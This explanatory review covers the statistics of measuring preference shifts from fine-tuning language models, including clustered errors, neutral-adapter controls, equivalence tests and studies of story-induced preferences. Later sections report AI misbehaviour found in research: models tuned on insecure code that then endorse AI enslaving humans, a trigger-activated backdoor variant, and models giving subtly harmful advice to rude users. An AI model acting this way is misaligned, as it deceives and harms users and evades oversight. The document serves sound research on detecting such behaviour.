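Standard errors can take both groupings into account. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the clustered standard error as a sliding scale. If the answers within a cluster are perfectly correlated, the cluster counts as one observation, and if they are uncorrelated, the correction disappears. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which paired each of up to 2,700 biographical profiles with 116 survey questions, clustered its standard errors in two ways at once. The large effect of ideology remained statistically significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

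A profile of ten categories has a more complicated structure, because each task is compared with tasks from every other category. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) handles data of this kind, such as trade between pairs of countries, by treating each member of a pair as its own cluster and letting the clusters overlap. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, address the same problem.

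Resampling is often simpler than a formula. For two categories and two groups of adapters, it works like this:

1. Draw twenty spreadsheet tasks from the original twenty with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the emotional-support tasks.
2. Draw as many neutral adapters as the study trained, again with replacement, and then as many trait adapters.
3. Average the choice probabilities over the drawn tasks and adapters, using the same tasks for both groups, and take the difference.
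4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, also resamples whole clusters instead of single answers, but this method needs a reasonable number of clusters. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum for clustered standard errors, and puts the real false positive rate at 8–12% instead of 5% with 11 to 20 clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against standard intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points, and finds that they also fail with clustered questions. Four adapters per arm are very few by any of these standards, so a t interval, which is wider for small samples, handles their variation better.

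### A worked example

Suppose a base model chooses category X with probability 0.40. Four neutral adapters, trained with different seeds, give 0.43, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.49. Four trait adapters give 0.58, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.66. The averages are 0.46 and 0.62.

| Comparison | Difference in probability | 95% interval | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait adapters minus base | 0.22 | 0.16 to 0.28 | 0.90 |
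| Neutral adapters minus base | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Trait adapters minus neutral adapters | 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.22 | 0.65 |

For the last row, the variances of the two groups are 0.00067 and 0.00133. The standard error of the difference is √((0.00067 + 0.00133)/4), or 0.022. With so few adapters, the 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96.

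A company deciding whether to replace the base model with the tuned one needs the shift of 0.22, because its users will experience the whole change, but a researcher claiming that the trait in the data changed the preference needs the 0.16.

Log odds make shifts from different starting points comparable. A rise of 0.65 in log odds multiplies the odds of choosing X by about 1.9. That raises a probability from 0.46 to 0.62, or from 0.90 to about 0.945. The effect on the odds is the same in both cases, but the first increase in probability is more than three times as large as the second.

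A study with only one adapter per arm could have found a difference anywhere from 0.09 (0.58 against 0.49) to 0.23 (0.66 against 0.43). With four per arm, every trait adapter has a higher value than every neutral one. Eight adapters can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, and only two of those put the four highest values in one group, which gives a p-value of about 0.03 without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. With three adapters per arm, there are only 20 ways, so the lowest p-value this test could give is 0.10.

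Smaller shifts need more seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos use a standard formula for the number per arm:

n ≥ 2 · ( (1.96 + 1.28) · σ / Δ )²

Here σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect. The formula assumes a 90% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. In the worked example σ is about 0.032, so detecting a shift of 0.05 would take about nine seeds per arm. For their own accuracy scores, Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed 11 seeds for their largest effect and about 40 for another, and did not have the resources for either. These numbers are rough because σ is uncertain. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated it at 4.4 points from three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

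The interval of 0.10 to 0.22 covers only variation between seeds on one set of tasks. To generalise to other tasks, the researcher would also need to resample the tasks, which usually widens the interval.

### Criteria for a meaningful shift

A difference can be statistically solid and still not be a change of preference. It is reasonable to ask that a shift be:

- larger than the shift the neutral adapters show
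- consistent across seeds and wordings
- reversed by training on the opposite data
- impossible to explain by incoherent answers or position bias
- larger than a margin set before the results were known

Kamal and colleagues' study is the best argument for comparing with neutral adapters. They used the Political Compass Test, which converts agreement or disagreement with 62 statements into a social and an economic score, each from −10 to +10. They fine-tuned each of four models on eight datasets, one rich in political text and one neutral for each of four kinds of task. For classification, the political dataset was news articles and the neutral one was IMDB.

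Political and neutral training data both moved the scores, and the researchers found no significant effect of the political content. Mistral's scores changed significantly on both axes after all eight training runs. Llama 3 8B changed an average of about 43% of its answers after political training and 41% after neutral training. A researcher who had trained only on the political datasets could easily have concluded that political text had changed the models' politics.

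The study doesn't establish that the two kinds of data have the same effect, though. The very small p-values for fine-tuning as a whole (down to about 10⁻⁴²) were calculated as if repeated tests of one adapter were independent, but the 2,693 test results come from 36 models. The researchers checked different seeds on only one dataset. The direction of the changes also varied with the data. When Llama changed an answer, it moved right 72% of the time after training on neutral conversations and left 74% of the time after political ones. In three of the four kinds of task, the neutral and political datasets mostly moved it in opposite directions.

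The neutral datasets also had different effects from one another. Of Llama's changed answers, 65% moved left after training on IMDB, but only 28% did after training on the neutral conversations. A single neutral dataset is therefore an unreliable baseline unless it closely matches the trait data. Running four seeds on it doesn't measure how much another neutral dataset would have moved the model. Training on several neutral datasets would help measure that variation.

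A consistent shift should appear in individual seeds and wordings as well as in their average. If three adapters shift by 0.02 and a fourth by 0.58, the average is 0.16, the same as in the worked example, but three of the four training runs hardly changed the preference. Agreement between adapters is not enough either, because a fault in the test may affect them all. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw commonsense scores fall by 3.0 points on average, with a drop in all twelve fine-tuned models they checked. When they asked the same questions in a more constrained format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. Running more seeds in the original format would not have revealed that the models still had the ability.

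Reversal rules out explanations based on what the two opposite datasets have in common, such as the emotional narration in stories of liking and of disliking spreadsheets. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) applied this logic to the preference of GPT-2, a small model, between two grammatical constructions. The researchers trained five seeds on each of four kinds of data. On average, the preference measure changed by +0.73 with data meant to amplify the preference, −0.43 with data meant to attenuate it, −0.29 with data meant to reverse it and +0.03 with control data. Every seed moved in the predicted direction. The reversed data had a smaller effect than the attenuated data, so opposite training need not produce equal and opposite shifts. A reversal may also be visible only relative to the neutral arm, as in the charity experiment in *Story Imprinting*.

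Incoherent answers can look like a change in values. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. One training set, ARC, consists of school science questions with one-letter answers. Llama Guard, a judge model, classified 27.0% of Qwen 4B's answers as harmful before ARC training and 48.7% after. But models trained on ARC often replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and Llama Guard flagged many of those replies as unsafe. The researchers recommend reporting every safety score alongside perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under another language model.

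The same study shows that a conclusion can depend on the choice of benchmark and judge. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama 8B was safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent. When Llama 1B was trained on general instructions, the share of answers that Llama Guard judged harmful fell between the first and last epochs, while the share that a second judge counted as complying with unsafe requests rose. The judges measure different things, since a model can respond to an unsafe request without saying anything harmful. Even so, a study with one benchmark and one judge could have reported either an improvement or a decline in safety.

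For forced choices, the corresponding checks are the probability on the permitted letters, the position term α and the number of invalid answers in each arm. Kamal and colleagues threw out a whole questionnaire if a model left any statement unanswered, which removed about 6% of the planned tests. If trait adapters fail more often than neutral ones, the remaining answers from the two groups may not be comparable.

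The margin matters because a large enough study can detect differences that have no practical effect. A difference should count as a shift only if the whole interval, not just the estimate, lies beyond the margin. The difference of 0.16 in the worked example would count with a margin of 0.05 but not with one of 0.15. One sensible margin is the change that a harmless rewording produces. Another is the smallest change that would affect users, if that is known.

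*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) builds a tolerance of this kind, ε, into its test. Both models answer the same prompts, and a program scores each answer from 0 to 1 on a property such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier batches to tell the two models' scores apart. The test then uses the network to bet on the next batch, starting with a wealth of 1. For each answer, the test multiplies the wealth by a factor that depends on how well the network separates the models, and divides it by exp(ε), so a difference within the tolerance does not increase the wealth on average. A difference counts as a shift if the wealth reaches 20. The chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks.

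With ε set to zero and up to 2,000 samples, the test detected even the least altered of ten deliberately corrupted versions of Llama 3 8B almost 80% of the time. It raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. To help choose a larger ε, Richter and colleagues measured how far the original model's toxicity scores move when only the sampling settings change. Because their test compares two particular models, it can show that one adapter differs from the base model, but not that training with another seed would produce the same difference.

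### Whether steadier answers show a trait

Fine-tuning may also make a model's answers more consistent, which is easy to mistake for the model acquiring a stable personality. To examine both, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, trained models on 2,467 personal essays labelled with the writers' Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extroversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They then gave the models a standard personality questionnaire in three formats.

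The variation in answers fell by about 15–33%. With each trait either high or low, there are 32 possible profiles, and the researchers counted how many a model could reproduce in full. The best result was three, compared with one expected from guessing. Gemma 7B reproduced three before fine-tuning and fewer after each kind of training.

Steadier answers do not show that a model has a trait. A model that answers "neither agree nor disagree" to everything, or always chooses option A, is perfectly steady. The paper's variance figures also cover answers given under 32 different target personalities, so variance may have fallen partly because the tuned models distinguished less between those personalities.

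Matching all five traits is a hard test, though. A model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would match only about 8% of full profiles, or two or three of the 32. The results are therefore compatible with a weak effect on single traits. But Rajput and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so differences this small can't be interpreted.

Consistent measurements make a small shift easier to detect, but they need to be consistent across different tests as well as different wordings. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) reviews personality tests of language models and notes that some researchers found stable profiles, while others found estimates that varied between questionnaires.

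### Testing many categories

A ten-category profile has 45 pairwise averages. If training changed nothing and a researcher tested each average at the 5% level, about two would appear significant by chance. Reporting only those two would give convincing but false evidence that training had shifted the model's preferences.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/45, or about 0.0011. Holm's method controls the same risk and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for shifts that later experiments will check, while Holm's method is better for a final claim about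 particular categories. *evalci* can apply either method to every pairwise comparison, which prevents researchers from correcting only for the comparisons they chose to show.

Correcting for multiple comparisons is difficult with few seeds. In the worked example, the permutation test gave a p-value of 0.03, the smallest possible with four adapters per arm, which fails at a threshold of 0.0011. Passing would take at least seven adapters per arm. A t-test on the same data gives a p-value below 0.001 and passes, but it assumes that results across seeds are normally distributed, which four values per arm can't confirm. Naming one or two categories in advance as the main test avoids most of this problem, and the other categories can then be reported as exploratory.

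### Showing that a preference did not shift

A result that is not significant may only mean that the study was too small. To claim that a preference stayed the same, researchers need an equivalence test showing that any shift is smaller than a margin they set beforehand. The usual version is two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, researchers can make the claim if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely inside the margin.

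Alderete, Betageri and colleagues used this method to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (October 2026). They trained 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 seeds per arm in the main comparison. Before any run, they fixed a margin of ±2 percentage points, about twice the standard error of one run on their 1,709 test prompts.

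With learning rates taken from earlier work, full fine-tuning scored 84.63% and LoRA 82.57%, a difference of 2.06 points with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. An ordinary test would have found a difference, because the interval excludes zero. The equivalence test was inconclusive, because the interval crosses the 2-point margin. The two methods would have counted as equivalent with a 3-point margin and as not equivalent with a 1-point margin, so anyone who set the margin after seeing the interval could have chosen the result.

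The researchers then searched for the best learning rate for each method on separate data and repeated the comparison. LoRA now led by 0.37 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.75, and the two methods were equivalent even at a margin of 1 point. The standard deviation between LoRA seeds also fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. A poorly chosen learning rate had caused much of the apparent difference between methods and much of the noise between seeds. These results are accuracy scores for small classifiers, so they provide little evidence about category preferences, but the same procedure can be applied directly to preference measurements.

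Suppose a second category in the worked example, Y, differs by only 0.01 between the trait and neutral adapters, with the same variation between seeds as before. With four adapters per arm, the 90% interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.054. This extends past a margin of ±0.05, so the result is inconclusive even though the estimate is almost zero. With fifteen per arm, the interval would run from −0.01 to 0.03, which is within the margin and would support the claim of no meaningful shift. Kamal and colleagues would need a test of this kind, with several seeds per dataset, to show that political and neutral data have the same effect.

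A claim that a whole profile stayed the same requires all ten categories to pass an equivalence test. The tests need no correction for multiple comparisons, because the claim fails if any one category fails, but they do need precise measurements in every category. The claim also requires evidence that the adapter learned its training data. An adapter trained at a learning rate close to zero would pass every equivalence test, but its results would not show whether the data can shift a preference.

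## Experiments that train a preference directly or imply it in the data

The most direct way to change what a model chooses is to train it on choices of the same kind. The shift is usually large, but it may only confirm that the model learned its training task. A less direct way is to train on texts in which a character seems to like or dislike an activity but never chooses between activities. A shift here is more surprising, because the model has to apply what it learned from descriptions to choices.

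### Training on the choice itself

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) trained 50 LoRA adapters on the open model Qwen3-8B. They assigned each adapter its own target item, such as an accordion or a bolt cutter, from a randomly generated list. Each prompt offered four or five items, and they used DPO to train the adapter to choose its target over the others. The adapters had rank 16 and were trained for six epochs.

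The researchers then tested each adapter on 160 prompts in which the favourite appeared among items that were new to the model. On average, training raised the rate of choosing the favourite from 27% to 88%, which multiplied the odds by about 20. Random choice would give 20–25%, so the base model had almost no preference for the favourites.

The experiment had no neutral adapter, but this conclusion hardly depends on one, because practice at choosing from lists could not by itself make 50 adapters favour 50 different items. The 160 prompts don't show whether the preference extends to a category. A model that always picks the accordion might also favour violins over vegetables, or it might have learned about only that one word.

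The training had a side effect that a test offering only lists of items would have missed. Jiang and colleagues gave 20 of the models 225 programming problems and told them to use a particular word when naming functions and variables. Models told to use their favourite word wrote solutions with fewer comments, type hints and lines of code. Control words made little difference, and models trained to avoid a word wrote longer solutions when they had to use it. The researchers' explanation is that the favourite word makes the model more confident in whatever it is doing.

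### Training a preference between values

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) trained models to put one value above another. They had GPT-4o write 12,000 dilemmas, 4,000 for each pairing of honesty, justice and autonomy. In one dilemma, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about homework. Telling the parents counts as honesty, and keeping the secret counts as respect for autonomy. A second language model checked the labels and proposed edits to 4,055 of the dilemmas.

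The researchers trained LoRA adapters on two Llama 3.2 models, with one billion and three billion parameters. The correct answer was always the letter of the option that served the favoured value, but the prompt did not identify that value. Before training, both models mostly picked whichever option came first or, in some cases, second. After supervised fine-tuning, they chose the favoured value in more than 98% of unseen synthetic dilemmas in all five languages tested. DPO worked almost as well.

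The rise from about 50% to 98% reflects more than a shift in values. The models' answers before training mostly reflected position bias, and training taught them to read the options and answer the question, in addition to teaching them which value to favour. Adapters trained on the opposite answers are a better comparison than the models before training.

A model could also score 98% by recognising how GPT-4o typically phrases an honest option. To check this, Agarwal and Choudhury had six colleagues write 60 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of values, and the adapted models still chose the favoured value more than 90% of the time. The preference therefore doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o's wording. But the measurement is imprecise, because 18 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 99%. The dilemmas also involve the same three values as the training data, so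 they test new wording but not new values.

### Separating the preference from the rest of the training

Agarwal and Choudhury trained an adapter that made the model favour honesty over justice when added to the base model's weights. When they subtracted the adapter instead, the model produced garbage. Subtraction should have simply reversed the preference if that was all the adapter had learned. They concluded that the adapter also contained the ability to follow the answer format, which subtraction had reversed as well.

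Their solution used a pair of adapters trained in opposite directions on a different pair of values. If Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes that these two adapters make to the weights, the opposite preferences should roughly cancel in their average, leaving what the training has in common:

Δ_shared = ½(Δ₊ + Δ₋)

They removed from the original adapter's change the part that lies along Δ_shared, which left an estimate of the preference alone, Δ_pref. The reversed model is then

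W_new = W_base + c₁Δ_shared − c₂Δ_pref

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that the researchers tuned on separate dilemmas. In the larger model, the reversed preference was at least 97% as accurate as one trained in the ordinary way, except for honesty against justice in Hindi, where the figure was 85%. The smaller model retained at least 80%. Here the average of two opposing adapters does the job of a neutral adapter, but with weights instead of answers.

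The same arithmetic failed to combine preferences. If honesty, justice and autonomy lie on one scale, adding a preference for honesty over justice to one for justice over autonomy should give a preference for honesty over autonomy. Instead, the combined model chose almost at random. The preference vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which suggests that each adapter had learned a rule for its own pair of values. A single adapter trained on both pairs might still form a consistent ranking. But there is little reason to assume that training an adapter on one pair of categories will shift the rest of the profile to match.

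### Retraining a whole set of utilities

Mazeika and colleagues tried to change many preferences at once. They simulated a citizen assembly in which language models answered for people with profiles drawn from US census data. For each forced choice, the assembly produced a distribution of votes. They then used supervised fine-tuning to match Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to those distributions.

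Before training, the model already agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions. Training raised this to 90.6%, removing about two-thirds of the disagreements, but the overall accuracy doesn't show which categories changed. A map of the model's utilities alongside those of simulated politicians showed a visible decrease in its political bias. The extent to which the model's open-ended choices followed its utilities fell only slightly, from 36.6% to 30.0%.

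Some of the reduced bias may come from how divided the assembly's votes were rather than from its views. A varied group of citizens will often split its vote, and training on those splits could make a model's preferences weaker as well as different. A control model trained on votes that were just as divided but had different majorities would show how much of the change came from the assembly's opinions.

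### Preferences that appear only in the narration

In all these experiments, the training data contain the answers to the later test questions. The spreadsheet experiment in *Story Imprinting* was designed to avoid this. GPT-5.4-mini wrote dialogues in which one person helps another with a spreadsheet or through a difficult event such as a bereavement. The helper gives competent advice in both cases and never mentions a preference. Kimi-K2, an earlier model in the same family as Kimi-K2.6, then turned each dialogue into a short story by adding narration.

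The three datasets contained 4,000 stories each. In the "likes" stories, the narration suggests that the helper enjoys spreadsheets and dislikes giving emotional support. In one, for example, the helper's fingers settle on the keyboard like a pianist's. The "dislikes" stories reverse this, with helpers who hesitate before spreadsheets and warm to emotional conversations. The neutral stories describe ordinary actions and surroundings.

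Two language models checked the stories, and the researchers discarded any story in which either model found a passage that named the helper's attitude. The remaining hints could still be strong. The filter rejected words such as "distaste" and "reluctance" but allowed descriptions of feelings, and its instructions give dread settling in a character's chest as an example of acceptable narration. A helper who feels dread when a spreadsheet opens comes close to stating a dislike. However, no character in the stories chooses between the two kinds of task.

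The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on each dataset using rank-32 LoRA adapters, for one epoch and with four seeds. In every training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes it. The test was instead a forced choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, and it covered all 400 pairs in both orders.

They also tested a pair of categories that didn't appear in the training stories: logic tasks, such as solving hard Sudokus, and comfort-media tasks, such as choosing a romance novel to suit someone's mood.

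| Arm | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic over comfort media |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 before fine-tuning | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral stories | 43% | 36% |
| "Likes" stories | 66% | 61% |
| "Dislikes" stories | 16% | 32% |

On the trained pair, one trait arm was 23 points above the neutral arm and the other was 27 points below it (+0.9 and −1.4 in log odds). This is good evidence that the narration changed the model's choices, because the shifts go in opposite directions, are much larger than the 7-point effect of neutral stories, and come from datasets that share one pool of dialogues.

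### The uneven effect on untrained categories

The results on logic and comfort media are less balanced. The "likes" stories raised the choice of logic tasks by 25 points over the neutral arm, about the same increase as for spreadsheets. The "dislikes" stories lowered the choice of logic tasks by only 4 points, which could be noise with four seeds per arm. In log odds, the shifts for logic tasks are +1.0 and −0.2.

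A floor effect doesn't explain this difference, because the same "dislikes" adapters brought spreadsheets down to 16%, below the 32% for logic. Perhaps liking spreadsheets suggests a general taste for analytical work, whereas a dislike of them may not extend beyond spreadsheets. But the "dislikes" stories also show the helper enjoying emotional support, and by the same reasoning that liking could have spread to comfort media. The difference may also come from the particular 20 logic tasks and 20 comfort-media tasks that the researchers wrote.

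*Story Imprinting* also reports results from other categories, including two more untrained pairs for the spreadsheet adapters and a second experiment that used the same procedure with stories about Latin and botany. The table compares adapters trained in opposite directions. The last column is the difference between them in log odds, calculated from the average probabilities.

| Test pair | "Likes" | "Dislikes" | Difference in log odds |
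|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets over emotional support (trained) | 66% | 16% | 2.3 |
| Logic over comfort media | 61% | 32% | 1.2 |
| Tabletop strategy over heartfelt writing | 41% | 24% | 0.8 |
| Investing over celebrations and gifts | 50% | 37% | 0.5 |
| Latin over botany (trained) | 81% | 22% | 2.7 |
| Ancient Greek over zoology | 84% | 28% | 2.6 |
| Cryptography over mycology | 70% | 50% | 0.8 |
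| Linguistics over geology | 77% | 62% | 0.7 |

All six untrained pairs moved in the expected direction. The preference for Latin carried over almost completely to Ancient Greek but much less to the more distant subjects. Some of the transfer to Greek may come from task similarity, since translating a short Greek passage is nearly the same request as translating a short Latin one. The smaller differences for cryptography and linguistics are more convincing evidence of a broad preference, because those tasks have less in common with the stories.

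The researchers repeated both experiments on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with three seeds per dataset. The model chose spreadsheets 24% of the time before fine-tuning, 67% after the "likes" stories and 19% after the "dislikes" stories. The neutral stories also moved it substantially away from spreadsheets, so it chose them only slightly less often, if at all, after the "dislikes" stories than after the neutral ones. In this replication, the "likes" stories seem to account for most of the difference between the "likes" and "dislikes" results.

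Liking does not always have a stronger effect than disliking. In GPT-4.1's choices between Latin and botany, the probability of choosing Latin was 43% after the "likes" stories, 30% after neutral ones and 15% after the "dislikes" stories, so liking and disliking shifted it from the neutral result by similar amounts. The direction of the neutral effect also depends on the model, as the same neutral spreadsheet stories moved Kimi-K2.6 towards spreadsheets and GPT-4.1 away from them. A neutral adapter trained on one model therefore can't provide the baseline for another.

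### Why stories about people affect an assistant

The stories change what an assistant chooses even though they describe human characters and never mention an AI. *Story Imprinting* attributes this to similarity between the model's internal states. When a model writes a scene with a helpful, knowledgeable character, its internal state resembles the one it has when it answers a user helpfully, so a behaviour it learns from such scenes also appears in its answers.

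According to an alternative explanation, the persona selection model, a language model can imitate many characters, and fine-tuning gives it evidence about which one the assistant is supposed to be. The researchers think their results complicate this view, because a third-person story about a character called Mai provides no direct evidence about the assistant. In preliminary experiments, stories about AI characters did not affect the assistant significantly more than the stories about people.

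If similarity matters, the assistant should learn more from characters that resemble it. The researchers tested this by training Kimi-K2.6 on stories with helpful and dismissive characters, giving each type a harmless quirk. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive ones about crows, with the topics swapped in half of the runs. In later conversations, the assistant showed the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. The gap narrowed to about 30% versus 20% when the dismissive characters were replaced with polite ones who asked for help instead of giving it.

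When a system prompt told the assistant to be dismissive, the dismissive character's quirk became the more common one. The model had therefore learned both quirks, and the prompt determined which one appeared more often. If preferences behave the same way, one adapter could have different profiles under different system prompts, and a profile taken without a system prompt would show only one of them.

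An adapter can also give a model a disposition that appears only after a particular event. The researchers trained models on 6,000 stories, including 100 in which a helper responds to an insult with subtly harmful advice. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which a simulated user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. Kimi-K2.6 with a LoRA adapter did so in 18.6% of the rude conversations, compared with 5.0% after training on harmless stories only. In some of these cases, the model may have been giving in to an angry user. In a stricter test on GPT-4.1, where the insult had nothing to do with the advice, the effect appeared only after training on 2,000 such stories. A category profile would not show this behavior because it uses only calm, polite questions.

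Training settings can affect whether an effect appears. In another experiment with quirks, the characters differed only in the university named on their clothes or cups. Kimi-K2.6 showed the elite-university characters' quirk in 44.7% of conversations and the other characters' quirk in 13.0%. When the researchers raised the learning rate fivefold and doubled the batch size, the rates were 26.5% and 23.3%, and the difference was no longer clear.

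### When control data move the preference

In the moral-priorities experiment, the baseline stories alone raised GPT-4.1's rate of choosing the future-focused charity to 69%. *Story Imprinting* repeats that experiment on Kimi-K2.6 with rank-32 LoRA adapters and four seeds per dataset.

| Arm | Chooses the future-focused charity | Future-focused answers to open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 before fine-tuning | 13.1% | 23.3% |
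| Baseline stories | 63.4% | 61.3% |
| Elite advocates favour the future | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Elite advocates favour the present | 68.5% | 61.8% |

The baseline stories raised the log odds of choosing the future-focused charity by 2.4, while the two trait arms differed by only 0.7. Most of the change from the original model therefore does not depend on which universities the advocates attended.

When elite advocates favoured the present, Kimi's charity choices were 5 points further towards the future than after the baseline stories, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Nearly all the expected effect in Kimi came from the arm whose elite advocates favoured the future, while nearly all the effect in GPT-4.1's charity choices came from the arm whose elite advocates favoured the present. The difference between the two trait arms is more reliable than either arm's difference from the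 baseline, because it had the expected sign in both models and on both tests.

The baseline stories are not neutral in content either, since half argue for protecting future generations and half for helping people alive today. A model that learned to repeat this mixture might move towards 50%, but both models went well past 50% in the charity test. Perhaps the future-focused arguments were more persuasive, or training on any moral debate has this effect. Stories on an unrelated subject would help distinguish these explanations.

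Fine-tuning also made GPT-4.1 more willing to take a side. Before training, a large share of its answers to the open questions were mixed, and afterwards almost none were. After training on the baseline stories, the share of future-focused answers hardly changed, so the drop in mixed answers must have mostly raised the present-focused share. This training moved the model's charity choices strongly towards the future but moved its open answers, if anything, towards the present. Reporting only the future-focused share would have hidden the shift in the open answers.

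### Favourable text that weakens a preference

Training a model on data that supports a position can make it less favourable to that position than before. In a LoRA experiment on animal welfare, researchers wrote pairs of short passages on the same subject that differed in one feature of style. For example, one passage might describe a moral duty to free a trapped animal, and the other a protocol for freeing it. For each of ten such features, they trained separate adapters on 100 passages with the feature and 100 without it. They used five seeds on each of two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 200 adapters.

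The test used 50 questions, such as whether shoppers should switch to cage-free eggs, each with one answer in favour of animal welfare and one against. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave the two answers. Training on passages with moral vocabulary, emotional words, a narrative structure or any of four other features produced models more favourable to animal welfare than training on matching passages without the feature. Hedged claims and concrete sensory descriptions had the opposite effect.

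Those comparisons are between adapters, and the results differ when the adapters are compared with the original model. Llama strongly favoured the pro-welfare answers before any training, and only three of the ten features strengthened that preference. With most of the others, even the more favourable passages weakened it, though less than their counterparts did. Mistral started with a weaker preference, and more of the features strengthened it.

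The researchers think the preference weakened because Llama had learned it from a vast range of text, and training on 100 short passages about a narrow subject replaced some of that breadth. Training adapters on 100 passages about an unrelated subject would test this. If the preference weakened as much, the cause would be fine-tuning on a small dataset rather than the content of the animal passages.

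Style could also explain part of the difference between features. An earlier version of the test measured how well a model predicted text about animal welfare. It showed an effect of moral vocabulary, but that effect turned out to come from shared words such as "cruelty". The final test matches the vocabulary of the two answers but not their grammar. The pro-welfare answers tend to be plain assertions, while the others more often contain a concession followed by "but". A model trained on confident prose might therefore prefer the pro-welfare answers regardless of what it had learned about animals.

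## Experiments that train a narrow behaviour and test for wider change

The spreadsheet stories changed choices between subjects they never mentioned, though the effect was usually weaker for less similar subjects. Experiments on emergent misalignment test for a much wider spread, in which a model trained to give one kind of harmful answer also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

### The insecure-code experiment

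In a study first reported in February 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplies code with security flaws without warning the user. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

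The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control models that did not become misaligned. One was trained on the same prompts with secure code, so practice at coding is not the cause. The other was trained on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. The assistant's answers in that training data were the same as in the main experiment, so the flawed code can't be the whole cause. The difference was that the code now helped the user instead of harming someone who hadn't asked for insecure code.

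The researchers also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken one, which had lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused malicious requests much more often but was more misaligned on several tests, including one of deception, so weaker refusals don't explain the effect.

In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the user's message. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise.

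### Stronger effects from bad advice

The effect was weaker in open models. After training on insecure code, Qwen-Coder-32B gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and 33% of its answers were incoherent. Another group therefore built "model organisms", named after the simple species that biologists study. They used GPT-4o to write three datasets of harmless questions with harmful answers: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement to take up extreme sports unsafely.

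Models trained on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent. The effect appeared in all nine Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, although the Gemma models were harder to misalign. The misalignment also extended beyond the training subject. In the model trained on sports advice, 90% of the misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

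A single rank-1 adapter on one matrix, in one of the 48 layers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, was enough to produce the effect. At rank 1, the adapter's B matrix is a single column, so the adapter can only add more or less of one fixed vector to the layer's output, whatever the question. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on sports advice, 16% after medical advice and 21.5% after financial advice. More than 99.5% of its answers were coherent.

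### What the coherence filter does to the rates

Most of these studies use a scoring rule from the original experiment, in which a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. In *An Emergent Mirage*, for example, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that without the coherence requirement, measured misalignment would rise whenever a model became less fluent.

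Researchers apply the coherence requirement in two ways, and the resulting rates are not comparable. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 33 are incoherent and 6 are coherent but misaligned. The misalignment rate is 6% if the researchers divide by all the answers, and about 9% if they first drop the incoherent ones, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) does. The two methods give almost the same rate when 99% of a model's answers are coherent.

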